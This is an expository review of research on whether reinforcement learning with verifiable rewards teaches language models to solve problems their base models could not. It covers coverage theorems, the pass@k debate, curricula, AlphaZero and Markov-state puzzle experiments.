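The proof uses one prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner can sample from the base model or any other policy in the class, but the hidden response is rare under a policy unless that policy's parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner must either search for that direction, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of parameters, or sample from the base model until the response turns up.

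The theorem assumes that training changes only the last layer of the network and that the learner gets information about responses only by sampling them. Its bound is for the worst case and applies to every algorithm that meets these assumptions, whatever its loss. A method that estimated values would face the same bound as filtered SFT, so the theorem cannot show that GRPO is limited by its resemblance to supervised learning.

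The theorem also does not rule out learning from easier problems, since its construction has only one prompt. Foster and colleagues also show that exploring token by token can require exponentially less computation. Suppose the best policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the base model does. The whole response is then $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as likely, but no single token is hard to find. Their algorithm can use this if the best policy has a suitable form and the learner can restart from partial responses. The algorithm still uses the text so far as its state, so treating the history as the state does not by itself make exploration require exponential computation.

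Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar barrier for performance across many prompts. If the base model gives the correct response probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient needs a number of reward checks that grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. To improve on prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, it may need about $k^N$ checks for a response of $N$ tokens, each with $k$ possible values. If a verifier checks every token as the model writes it, the worst case falls to about $Nk$.

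In their simulation, with $N = 128$ and $k = 32$, these two numbers are about $10^{192}$ and 4,096. The simulation used 32 kinds of prompt, and on four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training with a reward only at the end improved none of the four, while rewards for each token raised their average. As in Foster and colleagues' theorem, only the last layer learns. Each prompt also has exactly one correct response, whereas a mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, which makes a success easier to find.

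### Learning from other problems

Step 2 of the argument would hold for a model that stored a separate probability for every response to every prompt. In a network, the shared parameters connect them. After a small gradient step of size $\eta$ that raises the log-probability of a sampled response $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probability of another response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ changes by about

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

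If the two gradients point in similar directions, $y'$ becomes more likely although the model has never sampled it.

Zhu and Han tested this on 22 held-out problems that the base model had failed in 64 attempts. GRPO training on other problems raised average accuracy on them from 0.6 to 23.9 percent. The gain can hardly come from learning the answer format, since the base model already solved 83.5 percent of MATH-500. The set is small, but a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, also improved on it, from zero to 16.5 percent.

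Step 3 describes only the first round, when the model being trained is still the base model. Once the model has improved, it also samples different responses.

Suppose a task has two stages and the base model gets each stage right 1 percent of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.01 percent of the time. If the training set also contains easier problems that require only the first stage, training can begin on those, because with eight samples per prompt, 7.7 percent of their groups contain a success.

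| Training so far | First stage | Second stage | Whole task | Groups of eight with a success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| On the easier problems | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Then on the whole task | 90% | 90% | 81% | over 99.99% |

The first success on the easier problems takes about 100 samples on average, and the first success on the whole task then takes about 111. Without the easier problems, the whole task would take 10,000 samples on average to solve once. Filtered SFT could produce every update in this example.

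With two stages, one could still object that the base model would have found the answer in 10,000 attempts. With five stages, each with a 1 percent success rate, its chance of success is $10^{-10}$, and no practical number of attempts would be enough. If there are problems that end after each stage, and training raises the success rate on each stage to 90 percent before the next begins, the first successes take about 620 samples in total, compared with ten billion for the direct route. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves an exponential saving of this kind when the number of samples needed for each of $K$ stages is the $K$-th root of the number needed for the direct route.

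The sketch assumes that the easier problems exist and that what the model learns from them carries over to harder ones. Without problems that reward the first stage alone, an attempt that gets only that stage right earns zero, the same as a useless one. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) likewise finds that going from easy to hard gives a better performance guarantee only under certain conditions. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems produces some of this ordering automatically, because problems without successes contribute no reward signal until progress on others lets the model solve some of them.

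Zhu and Han made hard problems easier by including part of a solution, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.2, in the prompt as a hint. Before training, showing Qwen3-1.7B a quarter of the solution raised its chance of at least one success in eight attempts on the 147 problems from 2.2 to 34.0 percent. They then trained the model on 128 of these problems with GRPO and gradually withdrew the hints.

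The model trained with hints averaged 47.3 percent across nine benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 44.3 percent for ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. On the 22 problems set aside, it scored 31.8 percent compared with 23.9, a difference of less than two problems. Both runs used the same GRPO update, so the gain came from the prompts. But the hints brought in knowledge from a stronger model, and the experiment does not show that a model could make the same gain without them.

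### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is one of Yuan and Xie's examples of reinforcement learning that discovers new strategies. It also shows that a program can surpass its starting point with supervised losses. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

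The network receives a board position and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the game's outcome, $v$. The first term of the loss fits $v$ to the actual outcome $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second fits $\mathbf{p}$ to targets $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ by cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT. The last term keeps the parameters small.

The targets come from a tree search. Before each move, the program plays out many possible continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and outcome predictions. Moves that look promising get more visits, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is based on the visit counts. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.20 and the move gets 75 percent of the visits, the loss pushes its logit up in proportion to the difference, 0.55. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

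Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero with random parameters and gave it only the rules of chess. After four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The team used 5,000 processors to generate games and 64 to train the networks.

If the search simply returned the network's own probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ would equal $\mathbf{p}$, the gradient of the second term would be zero, and the network would learn nothing about which moves to choose from the same loss. The search makes the targets better than the network's own choices. In GRPO and filtered SFT, the verifier provides the learning signal by separating right answers from wrong ones, which it can do only when the samples include a right answer. Any limit on what can be learned comes from how the algorithm produces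 its training data, not from the loss.

Self-play also avoids the problem of prompts without successes. A random player facing an equally weak opponent wins some games, so the outcomes are informative from the start. Against Stockfish, it would lose practically every game and, like a language model on a problem with $p = 0.0001$, have almost no successes to learn from.

Yuan and Xie attribute the success of programs like AlphaZero to compact Markov states. AlphaZero receives such a state, the board position, but it also has exact rules to search with, an opponent that improves as it does, and a network that predicts outcomes. We therefore can't tell from its success how much the compact state contributed. Measuring that contribution requires an experiment that changes only what the model receives.

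## Whether trained models solve what the base model could not

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should solve everything the trained model solves, given enough attempts. Researchers usually check this using pass@k with a large k. Unlike coverage theorems, which describe the worst case, pass@k measures how particular models perform on particular problems.

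### What pass@k can and cannot detect

To estimate pass@k on one problem, researchers draw $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

Training can raise this score at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90 percent but lowers it on the second to 0.05 percent.

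| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 52% | 56% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but it has almost lost the second problem.

One weakness of the test is that it counts lucky guesses as solutions. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024 attempts. A model that can rule out most numbers would guess correctly more often without solving the problem.

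The result also depends on the number of attempts. After 256 failures in a row, a model's success rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 1,024 failures, the limit is 0.3 percent. More failures would lower the limit but could never show that the rate is zero, since a language model gives every finite response some probability. Saying that the base model could not solve a problem therefore means only that it did not solve it in the attempts made.

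### The 2025 debate

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On all the mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

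Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether guessing explained the base models' success. They read all the reasoning that led to right answers on GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

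They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under a model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses to two AIME problems was no higher than on many of its own responses. But because perplexity is an average, it can stay low even when a decisive step is very improbable. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4 percent.

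A model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from a stronger model adds abilities and reinforcement learning does not. The six reinforcement-learning algorithms they compared all gave similar results. In the later MaxRL experiments, however, training raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of eight comparisons, so training a model on its own samples doesn't always reduce the range of problems it can solve.

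*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued instead that prolonged training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. It suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too early for real exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

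Wen and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

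The trained model did not lead on every test. The base model soon found correct solutions too on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may have marked down base-model solutions that were terse but sound. When Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems themselves, they found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. These counts don't support the result, though they are too small to overturn it.

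Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. Suppose 20 percent of responses reason correctly and 90 percent of those end in the right answer, compared with 10 percent of the rest. With large groups, the average advantage is then +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. The proof explains how rewarding answers can improve reasoning, but it concerns reasoning that the model already samples.

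### Formatting first, then a little reasoning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They applied the same autoencoder to the base model and all later checkpoints, which made the features comparable throughout training.

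The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks, new steps and formula delimiters. About 86 percent of the total increase came in the first 50 training steps. To test what these features do, the researchers added them to the base model's activity. The table gives percentages of test answers.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
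|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Base plus the strengthened features | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After 600 steps of training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Accuracy more than tripled on the measure that training rewarded, but barely changed when answers were graded regardless of format. The model had mainly learned to present answers in a format the grading program could read. This also fits the implausibly low starting scores in the experiments of Samineni and colleagues.

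Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate produced a larger gain. Accuracy on answers in any format reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the base model in that test. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems, so chance could still account for much of it.

Du and colleagues then picked out 29 GSM8K problems that the base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

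This result is weaker evidence against new capability than it may seem. The base model already solved these problems in 23.5 percent of single attempts, on average, so it could already solve most of them fairly easily. A test on such problems cannot show whether training would help with much harder ones. In another comparison, showing the base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0 percent. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4 percent. Prompting therefore reproduced nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

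### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the base model writes almost the whole solution and the trained model supplies only occasional tokens. At each token, the method compares the two models' most likely choices. It takes the trained model's choice if they differ and otherwise samples from the base model.

The main experiment used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of it trained with GRPO, and a hybrid that took only about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model. Pass@1 was 10.0 percent for the base model, 18.4 percent for the hybrid, and 19.3 percent for the trained model, so the hybrid recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

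That is still roughly 250 borrowed tokens in an average response. Each one also changes the text the base model continues from, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Zhang and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. The trained model always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2 percent, about 35 percent of the gain. Keeping that opening and using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7 percent. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent.

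They also tested the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's distribution. Their sampler raised the probability of each complete response to the fourth power, which favours responses that were already likely. On MATH-500, this recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain for three pairs of models, but on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. The trained models therefore learned something more specific than a preference for likely responses.

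The researchers then drew hundreds of samples per problem. The table shows pass@k in percent.

| Qwen3-4B | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base model matches the trained model's score at 256 attempts, as in the 2025 experiments. It does so sooner when the models are compared on equal amounts of text, because the trained model's responses were about twice as long. The base model scores 52.5 with 128 attempts, and the trained model scores 51.9 with 64 attempts, which produce about the same amount of text.

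At k = 256, the hybrid led the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was similar, but the confidence interval for that lead just included zero. Choosing one model at random for each whole response gave no such benefit. The trained model's decisions can therefore be useful on problems that it fails by itself, and its own pass@k understates what it learned. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never produce. The hybrid also requires running both models at every token.

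### Shortcuts that the base model did not find

No one knows exactly what is in the training data of a model pretrained on the open internet. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* avoids this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language of 20 letters.

The language has rules for replacing a letter with a string or the reverse. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the word "bae" can shrink to "bc" and then to "a". In pretraining, the model saw long chains of single replacements in both directions. In reinforcement learning, it got a long word and had to shrink it to one target letter. The reward was 1 if the output had the right form and ended in that letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

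The model could write only 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed one to four more single steps than would fit. To solve them, it had to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a", and pretraining contained no such shortcuts.

At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO training on problems no harder than the third of the five levels, the model solved problems at these two levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, it used mainly single steps, and it began to combine them after about 5,000 iterations. By the end, most of its combined steps were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints.

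This is good evidence that training can assemble a procedure the base model practically never produces. The trained model gained a shorter way to do the work, though, and with a higher length limit the base model might have solved the same words one step at a time.

The researchers also trained a model by filtered iterative SFT on the same prompts. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts too, but most of them broke the rules. To explain why GRPO did better, they count how often some feature, such as a faulty shortcut, appears in a group of $G$ responses with $n$ successes. If $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain it, GRPO's total weight on the feature is

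$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If one of two correct responses and three of six wrong ones contain a faulty shortcut, the weight on that shortcut is zero. Filtered SFT would still train on the shortcut in the correct response.

The researchers accept that, with unlimited samples and tiny steps, filtered SFT would update the model in the same direction as GRPO. With only four responses per prompt, GRPO's comparison with failures may reduce the noise. They did not test the signed variant of filtered SFT, which also uses failures, so the gap between GRPO and filtered SFT shows the value of wrong answers rather than a general advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised updates.

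A second experiment used Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The model first learned to remove one gate at a time through SFT. On problems too long for that method, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it was tested on 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, respectively, within 16 attempts per circuit, and every step was valid.

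The model had also learned more than fixed strings, since it applied its shortcuts to circuits with new variable names. On seven of nine occasions, it correctly used a related shortcut that training had never required. It had 11 chances to use a structurally different shortcut but never did, so the transfer was narrow.

### Combining known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* objects that the earlier experiment began with a large pretrained model, which may already have been able to combine operations.

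*Select and Improve* (2026) found a more limited effect. It trained two versions of a model to solve chains of algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. During SFT, one version saw two-part chains and the other saw only the separate skills. Both then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains improved considerably, while the other did not improve at all.

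This could be because the model lacked early successes to learn from. Starting reinforcement learning with two-part chains might have helped, since the model would have been rewarded for making a single correct connection.

*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69 percent, yet in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that transfer was easier in the reverse direction, with training on combined tasks also improving the single skills.

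These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models learned to combine skills when training rewarded them for doing so and their attempts sometimes succeeded. Practising each skill separately was rarely enough.

Pretraining affects how often those first successes occur. In the rewriting experiment, the researchers varied how often steps that shorten a word followed one another in the pretraining data. When the data contained long runs of these steps, reinforcement learning produced shortcuts early and often. A control dataset had about as many shortening steps overall but fewer in a row, and the model trained on it learned far fewer shortcuts.

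Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, also controlled what their models saw at each stage of training. The models could carry reasoning over to rare contexts only if they had seen a little of those contexts in pretraining. With the same total compute, adding a middle stage of training before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. How much reinforcement learning can add therefore depends on the starting model, and a negative result with one base model may not hold for another.

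### A few solutions from a teacher

When a model never succeeds on a problem, someone else can supply a solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to do this with as few outside solutions as possible. They first drew 256 responses per training problem to find the problems just within or just beyond the model's reach. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Each model went through three such rounds.

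Across five models, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely. It raised pass@256 by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 and lowered it by 18.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500.

The five starting models had failed a combined 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, they could solve 226 of these, though the totals imply that they could no longer solve 38 others. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this result because gains far outnumbered losses, whereas the two almost cancelled in the earlier experiment by Zhu, Liu and colleagues.

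The low starting scores are a more serious concern. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2 percent of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68.3 percent of the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, also in 256 attempts. Another starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored zero at pass@1 on AIME 2024, although Wen and colleagues had found the same model good enough to judge solutions to that competition. Perhaps a length limit cut the answers off, or the grading program didn't recognise their format. If so, some of the newly solvable problems may reflect shorter or better-formatted answers.

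The counts and percentages don't fully agree either. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply that 53 problems were unsolved before training, but the count is 86.

Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning afterwards, so their experiment supports combining the two but can't show how much each contributed. It does weaken any argument for a fixed ceiling, because even a few outside solutions may be enough for the model to get its first successes under GRPO.

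### Open problems in mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that no person had solved. In late October, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026).

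These results are much stronger evidence of capability than a benchmark score. A solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, and a complete proof leaves little room for a lucky guess. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Even if particular training methods have limits, the finished systems can find solutions that people have not written down.

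The proofs do not show which stage of training made this possible. To find out, one would have to give the same problems to the model from before reinforcement learning, with the same compute and tools, and check its proofs in the same way. One would also need to know whether the later training included solutions from people or other models. Using a single prompt does not resolve this, because a system can explore many approaches before it returns an answer.

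Pretraining was improving quickly at the same time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predict unseen text to calculate that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A stronger base model may solve more problems before any reinforcement learning, and it produces more successes for reinforcement learning to use, although better text prediction is not the same as better mathematics.

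Even complete records might not yield a single percentage for reinforcement learning's share of the credit. In the rewriting experiment, the base model alone solved none of the hardest problems, and reinforcement learning produced few shortcuts when the pretraining data lacked long runs of shortening steps. The solutions depended on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the credit could not be divided between them.

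## Giving the model an explicit Markov state

Yuan and Xie tested their claim about compact states by keeping GRPO and changing what the model receives before each move of a puzzle. One version receives the list of moves so far, another the current board, and a third both. If treating the history as the state causes the ceiling, the model given only the board should exceed it.

### The combination lock

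Yuan and Xie's introductory example is a simulated combination lock that takes ten correct choices to open. They trained two networks on it with deep Q-learning. The one that received the lock's current position solved it within 30,000 training steps, while the one that received the sequence of earlier actions had not solved it after 800,000.

With four choices at each step, there would be ten positions but more than a million complete action sequences. As with the sudoku histories, the second network has to learn which sequences are equivalent.

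Deep Q-learning doesn't use a weighted log-likelihood, but the network given action histories still failed. Changing the loss was therefore not enough to make this problem learnable.

### Replacing the history with the board

In the version for language models, the model receives the current board and outputs one move. A transition model then computes the resulting board. This repeats until the puzzle ends, with each new board replacing the old one in the prompt so that the prompt never grows.

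During training, a program that applies the puzzle's rules computes each new board. At test time a second network does this instead, so the system no longer needs the program. Yuan and Xie made this network by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples that each contain a board, a move and the resulting board. They used 174,000 examples for Sudoku, 91,000 for Sokoban and 108,000 for Futoshiki, a puzzle in which numbers may not repeat in a row or column and must obey inequality signs between some cells.

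They compared this "Markov" model with two others. The action-sequence model receives the starting board and the moves made since. The state-action-sequence model receives every earlier board and move, followed by the current board. All three must output only the next move, without written reasoning.

### What the two propositions compare

Yuan and Xie support the method with two bounds on how far training can fall short of the best policy $\pi^\star$. Let $H$ be the number of moves, $\pi^{(t)}$ the policy after $t-1$ updates and $J$ the expected total reward. Proposition 1 covers learning from action histories:

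$$J(\pi^\star) - \max_t J(\pi^{(t)}) \;\le\; H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\,C_{\text{hist}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$$

The left side is the gap between the best policy and the best one found during training. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates for algorithms like PPO. The statistical error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ measures how far the estimated advantages are from the true ones, as a root mean square over situations the current policy encounters. The factor $C_{\text{hist}}$ converts this into an error over the situations that the best policy would encounter:

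$$C_{\text{hist}}^2 = \max_{t,h} \sum_{\tau} \frac{p_\star(\tau)^2}{p_t(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a history consisting of a starting board and the first $h$ moves, and $p_\star(\tau)$ and $p_t(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the best policy and the current policy produce it. If the best policy often follows a history that the current policy almost never produces, the ratio is large, and small errors in the advantages can make the policy much worse. This is the same kind of coverage problem as in Foster and colleagues' bound.

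Proposition 2 covers learning from boards that a transition model supplies:

$$J(\pi^\star) - \max_t J(\pi^{(t)}) \;\le\; H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\,C_{\text{state}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}$$

The factor $C_{\text{state}}$ has the same form, but its ratio compares the probabilities of being at board $s_h$ and making move $a_h$, regardless of what came before. The last term accounts for boards that the transition model predicts incorrectly, where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the model's error rate.

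Suppose the current policy for a sudoku with ten blanks always writes correct digits but picks the blanks in random order, while a best policy fills them in a fixed order. There are 3,628,800 orders, so $C_{\text{hist}}$ is the square root of that number, about 1,905. $C_{\text{state}}$ is only about 35 because many orders pass through the same boards. The gap depends on which best policy we choose. If the best policy also picked blanks in random order, both factors would equal 1.

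Having few states doesn't guarantee a small $C_{\text{state}}$ either. Suppose a ten-step lock has four choices at each step, and any wrong choice jams it permanently. Only one history leads to each useful position, so the state representation has no useful histories to merge. For a policy that chooses at random, both factors are 1,024. A compact state helps with coverage only when the policy can reach the same useful state by many routes.

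The penalty for wrong boards grows quickly with the number of moves. With ten moves it is $2{,}000\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}$, so an error rate of one board in 2,000 gives a penalty of 1, which equals the entire reward for solving a puzzle. In practice, the transition models' errors had a much smaller effect. Replacing predicted boards with real ones changed the average success of Qwen3-4B's state-action-sequence models by at most 2 points.

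Both propositions are upper bounds, and a higher bound for one method doesn't prove that it performs worse. They also describe an algorithm that estimates an advantage for every situation with a small error, while GRPO's single number per attempt can be far from the true advantage of any particular move. The theory gives a reason to expect compact states to help, but it doesn't predict how much they should help in these training runs.

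### Results on three puzzles

Yuan and Xie trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for each type of puzzle and each kind of input. They first used a brief round of SFT on 4,000 to 10,000 examples to teach the models the task and the answer format. They then trained the models with GRPO on 10,000 puzzles for Sudoku and 6,000 for each of the other two types, with eight attempts per puzzle and a reward of 1 for solving it and 0 otherwise.

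The Sudoku puzzles had six blanks, the Sokoban puzzles needed at least 6 to 10 moves, and the Futoshiki puzzles had 8 to 10 blanks. The test set for each puzzle type contained 100 problems, and the models attempted each one 128 times. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts after GRPO.

| Model and puzzle | Moves only | Boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
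| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 67.4 | 79.8 |

The model given only the current board did best in every row. It also beat the moves-only model on all six tests with harder puzzles, which had more blanks or needed more moves than those in training. On the harder Sokoban puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 66.9 percent and the moves-only model scored 0.0 percent. Its smallest lead was on Futoshiki, also with Qwen2.5-3B, where it scored 28.3 percent against 24.9 percent.

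The next table shows pass@128 in percent, before and after GRPO, on the puzzles of ordinary difficulty. "Before" means after the brief SFT.

| Model and puzzle | Moves only | Boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 98 → 97 | 96 → 96 | 100 → 98 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 22 → 4 | 61 → 67 | 28 → 81 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 5 → 7 | 20 → 55 | 11 → 85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 23 → 0 | 100 → 90 | 99 → 94 |
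| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 37 → 1 | 41 → 50 | 14 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 94 → 84 | 100 → 94 | 98 → 96 |

When the model was given only the moves, GRPO lowered pass@128 in five of six cases, much as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. When the model was given the current board, GRPO raised pass@128 greatly in three cases and lowered it slightly in the other three, where it was already 98 or higher. By this measure, Yuan and Xie's claim that their Markov models consistently surpass the limits of their starting models holds in only three of the six cases.

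These effects are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of 100 test puzzles. The smaller differences are less certain, since Yuan and Xie give a single score for each setting. They also compare the trained models with models that had received only brief SFT, so passing the "ceiling" in this table means doing better than a weakly prepared starting point.

### How much comes from the boards

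The middle column separates two changes. Adding boards to the moves shows the model the current state but keeps the history. Showing only the current board then removes the history.

For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, showing the boards added 55.1 points and removing the history added another 18.7. Averaged over all six rows, the gains were 38 and 19 points, so about two thirds of the improvement came from showing the boards. The split varies a lot between rows. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, removing the history contributed slightly more than showing the boards, and for Qwen3-4B on Sudoku, showing the boards lowered the score by 2.4 points.

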